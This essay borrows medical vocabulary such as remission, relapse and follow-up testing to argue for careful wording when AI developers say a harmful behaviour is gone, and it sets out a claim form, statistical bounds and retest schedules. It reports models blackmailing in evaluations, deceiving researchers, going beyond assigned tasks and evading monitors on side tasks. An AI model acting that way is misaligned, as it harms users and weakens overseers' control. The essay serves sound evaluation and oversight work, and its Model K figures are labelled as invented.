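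The journal article that followed was much more careful. Persaud, Gay and colleagues (2013) reported in *Absence of detectable HIV-1 viremia after treatment cessation in an infant* that standard clinical tests had detected no virus, viral DNA or antibodies through 30 months of age. They named the tests and gave their detection limits. They also reported that more sensitive methods had found traces of viral RNA and DNA, and that a culture of 22 million resting immune cells, in which HIV can lie dormant, had produced no virus.

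The virus returned 27.6 months after treatment stopped. Luzuriaga, Gay and colleagues (2015) reported 16,750 copies per millilitre of blood plasma in *Viremic relapse after HIV-1 remission in a perinatally infected child*. By then the laboratory had cultured 64 million cells without growing any virus. If the culture would have caught every infectious cell, that result rules out more than about 47 infectious cells per billion at the 95% level. That limit was evidently too high to rule out a relapse. The new virus was 98.6% identical to the mother's and the doctors found no likely source of reinfection, so this was almost certainly a relapse.

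UMassMedNow (2014) collected the headlines, including NBC's "'Cured' HIV Baby is Infected, Doctors Find". CNN, CBS and the *New York Times* also used "cured". The child's doctor instead wrote, in *Statement on “Mississippi Baby” from Dr. Hannah Gay*, that the child "has come out of remission". Nobody had to withdraw the journal's main finding, because it covered only certain tests up to a certain age.

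Rennie and colleagues observe that the press overwhelmingly wrote of "cure" in cases like this, even where scientists had written of control. The hospital shares the blame here, because its own announcement had used the word. The "functional" in "functional cure" was meant to limit the claim, but it was easy to drop. A developer who writes that a behaviour has been "effectively eliminated" should likewise expect readers to remember only "eliminated".

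The field has since revised its vocabulary more than once. Tucker argued in *HIV Remission* that "remission" suits conversations with patients because nobody knows what will happen after an attempted cure. In an August 2022 word list, the HIV advocacy organisation AVAC (2022) advised against both "functional cure" and "remission" when sensitive tests can still detect a person's virus. In the October version, AVAC accepted "remission" when it is uncertain whether a person has been cured.

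BEAT-HIV's *Language for HIV Cure* (2024) defines three states. Cure is the removal of all virus able to replicate. Viral control means that, without treatment, standard tests detect no virus but more sensitive tests still do. Remission describes someone who seemed to have no virus able to replicate, but in whom it has returned or might reasonably return. This definition of remission fits the Mississippi child well, but it came a decade after the case.

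### How Anthropic words its results

Anthropic's statements about blackmail vary in a similar way. Its research page reports a "perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation" and then explains that "the models never engage in blackmail". The second phrase explains a test score, but quoted alone it reads as a claim about the models in every situation. Anthropic is more careful on its Alignment Science blog, where it writes that Claude Opus 4.5's 0% "reflects performance on our current eval suite" and guarantees nothing about other situations. This wording is close to "no evidence of disease" because it identifies the model and the tests, but it would be better if it also gave the number of runs and an upper bound on the rate.

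A later post by Lynch and colleagues mentions "substantial progress in mitigating" the behaviour in the original tests. That phrase isn't an exaggeration, but it could describe either a partial or a complete remission, so readers learn less from it.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the original study, comes even closer to the oncological phrase: "We have not seen evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments." The value of this statement depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. An oncologist finds no evidence of disease after a scan, and a developer making the same kind of statement about real use should say how many conversations were checked and how.

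Comparisons and percentages can also omit information the reader needs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour as comparable to its predecessor's, which is informative only to a reader who knows the predecessor's rate. The card does make clear that its results refer to the publicly available version unless stated otherwise. It also reports some increases, including in the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

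Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed 82% of the "safety gap" in one attempt to reduce deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model. Readers need the rates themselves, because this figure shows that some of the problem is left but not how much. If the gap is the distance from the starting rate of deception to zero, closing 82% of it leaves a rate of 0.9% when the model started at 5%, and 14.4% when it started at 80%.

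### A form for the claim

A developer could avoid most of these problems by filling in the same eight items every time. The example concerns an imaginary Model K, whose developer has tried to stop it falsifying records. **All its figures are invented.**

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version tested | Model K, version 2.1 |
| Behaviour | The definition the grader used | Altering or inventing an entry in a company record, even if the model later admits it |
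| Tests | Number of different prompts, runs of each, and the grader's error rate | 3,000 scenarios, one run each; the grader missed 10% of known cases |
| Result | The count and its 95% upper bound | 0 of 3,000, so a rate below 0.11% on such scenarios |
| Changed prompts | The other settings tried and the bound for each | 40 settings, 75 runs each, no cases; below about 4% in each |
| Later training | The kind, amount and number of runs | 16,000 harmless coding examples, five runs, no relapse |
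| Date | When testing ended | 1 December 2026 |
| What voids the claim | Events after which nobody should rely on it | Any change to the weights; tools outside the 40 settings; a confirmed case; proof that the grader misses more than it seemed to |

An event can void the claim without the behaviour having returned. If a customer fine-tunes Model K, for example, the old result no longer describes the customer's version. A single confirmed case of the behaviour immediately makes "no evidence" false, but the rate could still be below 0.11%, so the developer should withdraw the phrase and recalculate the rate.

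The form should also state whether the model seemed to recognise the tests, since a bound calculated from 3,000 runs applies elsewhere only if the model behaves the same way there.

### What would justify "removed"

Even if every item on the form is excellent, the model could still contain whatever produced the behaviour, so a developer also needs evidence about the cause to say "removed".

A developer can sometimes find the cause of a harmful behaviour and retrain without it. Anthropic describes training with and without a particular reinforcement-learning task to test whether it causes a problem, as suspected. If the behaviour appears only with the task, the developer knows the cause and can remove it. If it then retrains from a version of the model that never saw the task, it can say that the new model did not learn the behaviour from that task, rather than that the behaviour was removed.

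Blackmail is a harder case. Anthropic hypothesises that the model treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction, about how an AI would act. One of Anthropic's remedies is to train the model on new stories in which AIs behave well. This may work very well, but it counteracts the suspected cause without removing it, so "removed" would be the wrong word even if no test found any blackmail.

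The treated model should also need as much bad training as a relearning control before it shows the behaviour. A handful of runs could easily miss a difference, so failing to find one is not enough. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as the treated model needing 20% fewer examples, and then do enough runs to rule out anything larger.

Finally, the developer should repeat the whole treatment with different random seeds and on at least one other model, since a single success may be luck. Even then, "removed" would not mean that the behaviour can never return, because someone could teach it to the treated model just as they could to the control.

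### One claim at three strengths

Suppose that Model K's developer wants to announce, "We have removed record falsification." The evidence might support any of three statements.

With only 200 runs, on scenarios much like those in the safety training, the developer has shown suppression:

> On 1 December 2026, Model K 2.1 falsified no records in 200 test scenarios similar to its training data. It probably falsifies records in less than 1.7% of such scenarios. We have not tested it in other settings or after further training.

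With everything in the table, the developer can say more:

> As of 1 December 2026, we have found no evidence of record falsification in Model K 2.1. We found no cases in 3,000 scenarios (a rate below 0.11%) or in 40 other settings, and none after five rounds of harmless fine-tuning. This finding does not cover other versions or tools.

The third statement needs experiments that few developers will be able to run:

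> We traced record falsification to a scoring error in one training task, corrected the error and trained the model further. In ten repetitions on two models, the treated versions passed all our tests and took as long to relearn the behaviour as models that never had it. We consider the behaviour removed from Model K 2.1, although further training could teach it again.

### Objections to the medical wording

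Without an upper bound on the rate, "no evidence of" can become a hedge that no result contradicts. If Model K falsifies a record the next day, its developer can reply that it only claimed to have found nothing. A stated bound lets others test the claim. Suppose an outside tester runs 3,000 fresh scenarios of the same kind and confirms ten cases with the same grader. If the true rate were equal to the claimed bound, ten or more cases would turn up in only about one in 900 such tests, so the developer's claim was almost certainly wrong.

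A second objection is that the phrase sounds authoritative because it comes from medicine. "Complete remission" is informative in leukaemia because of records of earlier cases. Developers lack such records, so the term may make a test score sound more predictive than it is. There seems to be no complete answer to this objection. A developer can define the term and print the numbers beside it, but the history of "functional cure" suggests that readers will repeat the term without its definition.

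"Disease" also implies that the model was healthy to begin with, which may be false if pretraining produced the behaviour. The developer can easily fix this by writing "no evidence of blackmail" instead of "no evidence of disease", and by reporting how often the pretrained model and the untreated model misbehave on the same test.

Readers may still take medical wording to mean "cured", but plain language does not prevent that either. "Perfect score" is not a medical term, yet a news report still described the blackmail problem as "now considered solved". The best protection is probably to state the limits in the same sentence as the result, so that anyone quoting the result has to cut the limits deliberately.

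Developers could also leave out the medical terms and report a rate with its bound. Lynch and colleagues do almost this, naming the model that graded the runs and adding 95% confidence intervals to their counts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19 unauthorised interventions in 20 runs, the interval is roughly 76% to 99%. For a single test result, this is better than "no evidence of disease" because it is shorter and readers don't have to learn a definition.

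The medical terms are more useful for describing a model's history. "Relapse" means that the model once passed a test it now fails, which a single rate can't show. Two dated rates, such as "0 of 3,000 in December, and 14 of 3,000 in March after fine-tuning", show the same history and the size of the change.

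## Setting follow-up tests and responding when the behaviour returns

A claim that lists the events that would void it is useful only if someone retests the model when one of them happens. Oncologists have studied follow-up testing in large trials, with less encouraging results than many patients would expect.

### How oncologists schedule follow-up

Oncologists test most often when a relapse is most likely. After surgery for colorectal cancer, about 85% of recurrences come within 30 months and nearly all within five years, according to *The diagnostic accuracy of a single CEA blood test* (Shinkins, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017). One British trial therefore scheduled blood tests every three months for two years, then every six months for the next three years.

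Testicular cancer tends to return sooner. *Evidence-based pragmatic guidelines for the follow-up of testicular cancer* cites a study of one early-stage type in which 54 of 100 relapses came within six months, 80 within a year and 92 within two years. In another type, 90% of relapses came within two years, according to *Relapse detection in the Danish surveillance program*.

Breast cancer that responds to oestrogen has no such peak. *Reductions in recurrence in women with early breast cancer entering clinical trials* cites evidence that women who were free of disease after five years of hormone treatment had a roughly constant risk of recurrence elsewhere in the body for at least 15 more years. The 20-year risk ranged from 13% to 41%, depending on the size of the original tumour and how many lymph nodes it had reached. So a sensible follow-up schedule depends on the stage of the cancer as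 well as its type.

### Whether more testing saves lives

*Effect of 3 to 5 Years of Scheduled CEA and CT Follow-up* (Primrose, Perera and colleagues, 2014) reports on the FACS trial, which included 1,202 patients at 39 British hospitals. Surgeons had removed each patient's colorectal cancer, and tests had found no residual disease. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to four groups. The first had regular blood tests for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many colorectal tumours release. The second had regular CT scans, and the third had both. The fourth had no scheduled tests, except that some patients had a single scan after 12 to 18 months.

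The extra tests found more cancers that surgeons could still try to cure. Surgeons attempted a cure in 2.3% of patients with minimal follow-up and in 6.6% to 8.0% of those in the three intensive groups. But 18.2% of patients in the intensive groups died during the trial, compared with 15.9% in the minimal group. This difference may well be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 percentage points fewer deaths with intensive follow-up to 7.1 points more. *A randomised controlled trial to assess the cost-effectiveness* (Mant, Gray and Pugh, 2017), the trial's final report, puts the greatest plausible survival benefit at 3.8 points.

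The COLOFOL trial compared two follow-up schedules in 2,509 patients in Sweden, Denmark and Uruguay. One group had a CT scan and a CEA test at 6, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months after surgery, and the other only at 12 and 36 months. After five years, 13.0% of the first group and 14.1% of the second had died (Wille-Jørgensen, Syk and colleagues, 2018, *Effect of more vs less frequent follow-up testing*). After ten years, the figures were 27.1% and 28.4% (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and colleagues, 2024, *More vs Less Frequent Follow-Up Testing and 10-Year Mortality*). Neither difference was statistically significant. A more recent trial also found no survival benefit from intensive CT scans or CEA tests, according to OncoDaily's *PRODIGE-13 Trial Results*.

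A small benefit is still possible. Sørensen and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis whose best estimate was 24 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with intensive follow-up, with a range from 60 fewer to 9 more. COLOFOL compared five rounds of tests with two, rather than with none. In both groups, doctors treated about half of recurrences with the aim of a cure. Two rounds may have been enough to find most of the cancers that earlier treatment could help.

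FACS found fewer treatable recurrences than earlier studies. Primrose and colleagues think this is because they searched thoroughly for residual disease before the trial began, whereas many of the "recurrences" in earlier studies were cancers that the first tests had missed. A developer can avoid the same confusion by testing widely straight after treatment, including with changed prompts and tools. Otherwise, any harmful behaviour that remains will look like a relapse at the first follow-up.

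### Lead time and effective treatment

Early detection can appear to lengthen survival even when it doesn't, an effect called lead-time bias. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* gives the example of a man who learns at 67 that he has lung cancer and dies at 70. If a scan had found the cancer when he was 60 and he had still died at 70, he would have survived ten years after diagnosis instead of three. In a group of such men, five-year survival would rise from 0% to 100% although nobody lived longer. Earlier diagnosis saves lives only if earlier treatment works better than later treatment.

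Treating a relapse earlier does not seem to lengthen survival in ovarian cancer. A rise in the blood marker CA125 often comes months before a relapse causes symptoms. In *Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer (MRC OV05/EORTC 55955)*, Rustin, van der Burg and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 529 women in complete remission whose CA125 had risen either to begin chemotherapy straight away or to wait for other signs of relapse. Median survival was 25.7 months with early treatment and 27.1 months with delayed treatment, a difference that chance could easily explain. The early group started chemotherapy 4.8 months sooner, and their quality of life got worse, probably because of the drugs, according to *CA125 and Ovarian Cancer*.

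Other treatments may work better when doctors start them early. CancerNetwork (2026) reports on a trial in patients who still had traces of tumour DNA in their blood after colon cancer surgery. Chemotherapy reduced their three-year recurrence rate from 62% to 19%, although this analysis included only 36 patients. OncLive reports on a larger trial in which patients with such traces went longer without recurrence when they took a different drug, but the difference was not statistically significant.

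Developers should decide how they would respond to a relapse before they pay for more tests. Suppose a model handles 10,000 records a day and starts to falsify 0.4% of them, or 40 a day. Finding the problem three weeks earlier prevents 840 false records if the developer can replace the model immediately, but none if the developer has to wait those three weeks for a replacement. Developers have an advantage over oncologists because they can often restore an earlier version within hours.

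Lead time can also mislead people who compare developers. If two models relapse on the same day and both are fixed 60 days later, the developer that tests weekly can claim to have caught the relapse early, but its users have suffered just as much harm. The time from relapse to fix is a better measure than the time from relapse to detection.

### Events that should trigger a retest

A behaviour can't grow in a model with fixed weights, so it makes more sense to test after events that could change the result than at set intervals. The table proposes a schedule, but it isn't based on trials like FACS or COLOFOL.

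| Event | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint (a version saved during further training) | The main test with the same prompts and grader, the wider audit, and some secret prompts |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | The main test and a test of ability, on the customer's own copy |
| Changed system prompt | The main test under the old and new system prompts |
| New tools | Scenarios in which the model can use those tools, with and without them |
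| Better elicitation method (a new way to draw the behaviour out) | The new method on the current model and on saved earlier versions |
| Successor model | Everything, starting with a new baseline, plus a search of the training data for the old behaviour |

The saved versions help to tell a relapse from a behaviour that the earlier tests missed.

Running every test at every event would be expensive. A developer could start with a short test after minor changes and run the full set if the results look suspicious. The largest tests should come before events that are hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

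Small tests on fixed dates are still useful, because someone may change a system prompt or a tool without telling the testers. Developers should also make it easy for users to report problems. In FACS, scheduled tests detected only about two thirds of recurrences. Doctors found the rest through symptoms or while investigating something else.

### Keeping some tests secret

If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a known test, the score may improve much more than the behaviour does. Anthropic's training on scenarios close to its blackmail test had this effect. Published prompts can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the test or have learned the expected answer.

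One solution is to write a large pool of prompts at the start, divide it at random into sealed batches, and open a new batch at each major event. Random division keeps the batches about equally difficult, so their results are comparable. Once a batch's results have influenced training, the developer should treat that batch as a known test.

A separate team could hold the sealed batches, run the tests and tell the people training the model only whether it passed. In the ovarian cancer trial, the organisers similarly measured CA125 every three months but hid the results from the patients and their doctors, so that the results could not influence treatment before the random assignment. Even pass-or-fail results from the sealed tests reveal something about them if the people training the model request results often enough, because they can keep the changes that pass and discard the rest. Secrecy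 also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the prompts are any good, so at least one independent evaluator should see them.

### How repeated tests produce false alarms

As true relapses become rarer, a larger share of the alarms raised by follow-up tests are false. Shinkins and colleagues worked out what would have happened in FACS if doctors had investigated every CEA result above the usual threshold. The 6,609 tests would have led to 157 investigations, 89 of them false alarms. The proportion of investigations that were false alarms would have risen from 35% in the first year to 94% in the fifth, when few recurrences were left to find.

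Halving the threshold would have reduced missed recurrences from 56 to 38, out of 104, but raised false alarms from 89 to 924. The 89 false alarms all came from 29 patients, some of whom would have had more than five each. A model test can have the same problem if the grader consistently misreads the answers to certain prompts, so it's worth checking whether alarms keep coming from the same prompts.

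Chance also produces false alarms. If each test has a probability *α* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in *k* independent tests is

1 − (1 − *α*)ᵏ.

With *α* at 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm in 12 independent tests is 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 12 may have a false-alarm probability of at most 0.42%.

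Suppose a treated model shows the target behaviour 1% of the time, and a developer retests it 12 times in a year with 800 independent runs each time. If nothing has changed, each test should find about eight cases. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm threshold is 14 cases, and correcting for the 12 tests raises it to 17. The higher threshold also makes a real relapse easier to miss. The table shows the chance that one retest would detect a doubling of the rate to 2%.

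| Rule for declaring a relapse | Chance of a false alarm in 12 retests | Chance that one retest detects a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| At least 14 cases in 800 runs | 33% | 73% |
| At least 17 cases in 800 runs | 4% | 43% |
| At least 14 cases in 800 runs, then at least 48 in 3,200 new runs | 0.2% | 72% |

The last rule is the best. It needs the larger sample only after a first alarm, which would happen in about 3% of retests if nothing had changed. Oncologists also use confirmatory tests. In FACS, patients with a high CEA result had a second test before any referral to hospital, and *CA125 and Ovarian Cancer* reports that confirming a rise with a second test reduced false positives to below 2%.

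A developer that checks ten behaviours at each monthly retest runs 120 tests a year and should correct for multiple testing across all of them. It should also set its decision rule in advance, because otherwise it could respond to an unwelcome result by drawing new samples until one comes out clean.

A model with no known cases needs a different rule, because a single confirmed case makes "no evidence" false. Even so, that case may not be a relapse. A model that misbehaves at a constant rate of 0.05% would show no cases in about two thirds of 800-run tests, but would almost certainly show at least one case over 12 such tests. If the first 11 tests show no cases and the twelfth shows one, the developer should pool the results and report one case in 9,600 runs, since there would be little reason to think that the model had changed.

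### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that became rarer in one model and then returned in the next. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in a check. The check showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

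The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also rewarded the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

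Reused training data could then carry the habit into later models. Developers often use responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the rewarded responses mention goblins more often, so do the examples, and the next model learns to mention goblins from the start. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

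OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

This was not strictly a remission or a relapse, because the fall in GPT-5.4 came from withdrawing a prompt, which is not evidence that the weights had improved, and GPT-5.5 is a different model. The case shows why a successor needs its own baseline and why developers should search reused data for an old behaviour before training on it. The lead time also brought little benefit, because OpenAI measured the rise in November but did not find the cause in time to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5. Accepting that outcome was reasonable for a joke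 about goblins, but would be a poor choice for a harmful behaviour such as blackmail.

OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, lists the creatures and tells the model never to mention them unless they are clearly relevant. This controls the habit without removing it, because the weights stay the same. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. A harmful behaviour suppressed this way could return whenever somebody changed the prompt.

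Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to follow up, because OpenAI could count the word in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. No single word identifies deception or sabotage, so a comparable rise in either could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Choosing a response

Once a developer confirms that the behaviour has returned, the fastest response is often to **roll back**, or restore an earlier version of the model. This works best when a recent update caused the problem and the earlier version passes the test that the new one failed. The developer has to run that test on the earlier version first, because it may have the same fault. Rolling back also removes the update's other improvements, including any safety fixes, and it doesn't change copies that other people have downloaded.

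**Retraining** is the only response that might remove the cause. It is slow, and a second treatment can hide a behaviour so that only new cues trigger it, as inoculation prompting sometimes did. The retrained model therefore needs the full set of tests, not only the one that the old model failed. Retraining makes most sense once the developer knows where the behaviour came from. OpenAI, for example, could remove a particular reward and filter particular words, which is much more promising than adding general examples of good behaviour.

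The developer can also **restrict** the model, for example by adding an instruction, blocking a tool or requiring a person to approve certain actions. Blocking a tool is stronger than adding an instruction, because a model can ignore an instruction not to send confidential files but can't email them without access to email. Restrictions are quick and easy to reverse, so they are useful while the developer investigates. A temporary restriction may become permanent because the test scores look good with it in place, so the developer should report results with and without it.

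If the model is not yet public, the developer can withhold it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed in September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

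Neither article shows that these were old behaviours that had returned, so the case can serve as an example of how to respond but not as an example of relapse. Withholding a model protects users more reliably than any restriction, but it is expensive, and a developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to lower the standard. The decision was probably easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers already had a strong model. A developer can make such decisions easier by setting the standard before it sees the results.

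The developer should usually disclose that the behaviour has returned. Customers may have copies of the model with the same fault, and anyone relying on the earlier claim needs to know that it no longer holds. Other developers can learn from the cause, as they can from OpenAI's account of the goblins. The main argument against full disclosure is that the exact prompt might help people misuse the model. If that is a risk, the developer can announce the return and the affected versions immediately and publish the prompt after the fix.

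If a serious behaviour returns in a released model, it makes sense to restrict the model or roll it back straight away, tell customers, and then look for the cause and retrain. A minor behaviour, such as mentioning goblins more often, is less urgent.

### Who should retest a fine-tuned model

When a customer fine-tunes a model, neither the customer nor the developer can do all the follow-up testing well alone, because the customer knows the new data and how it will use the model, while the developer has the original tests, the baseline and the secret prompts.

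FACS divided this work by settling in advance who would take each sample, who would analyse it and what result required action. Patients gave blood at their own general practice, and one laboratory in Oxford analysed every sample. If a patient's CEA was too high twice in a row, the family doctor made an urgent referral to the local hospital.

If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer should run the standard tests before the new version goes into use, because it controls the weights and can test every customer's version in the same way. The customer should add tests of its own prompts and tools, since the developer may not know about them. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise patient records should check whether the model invents entries in those records. The contract should give the developer the right to suspend a model that fails.

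A model is harder to follow up once its weights are published, because the developer may never learn who has fine-tuned a copy. Whoever fine-tunes the model then has to retest it, because others may not know the new version exists. The developer can help by publishing a test set, a grader and the baseline results, while keeping some prompts for an independent evaluator. A small company may still lack the money or skill to run agent scenarios thousands of times. It could pay an outside evaluator, or at least avoid repeating the original developer's safety claim for an untested version.

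A third company may then build a product on the fine-tuned model and give it new tools. The simplest rule is that whoever makes a change is responsible for getting the model retested, even if somebody else runs the tests. Each company should also pass on a record of the version it started from, what it changed and the latest test results. Without it, the next company can't tell whether a behaviour has returned or was already there when it received the model.
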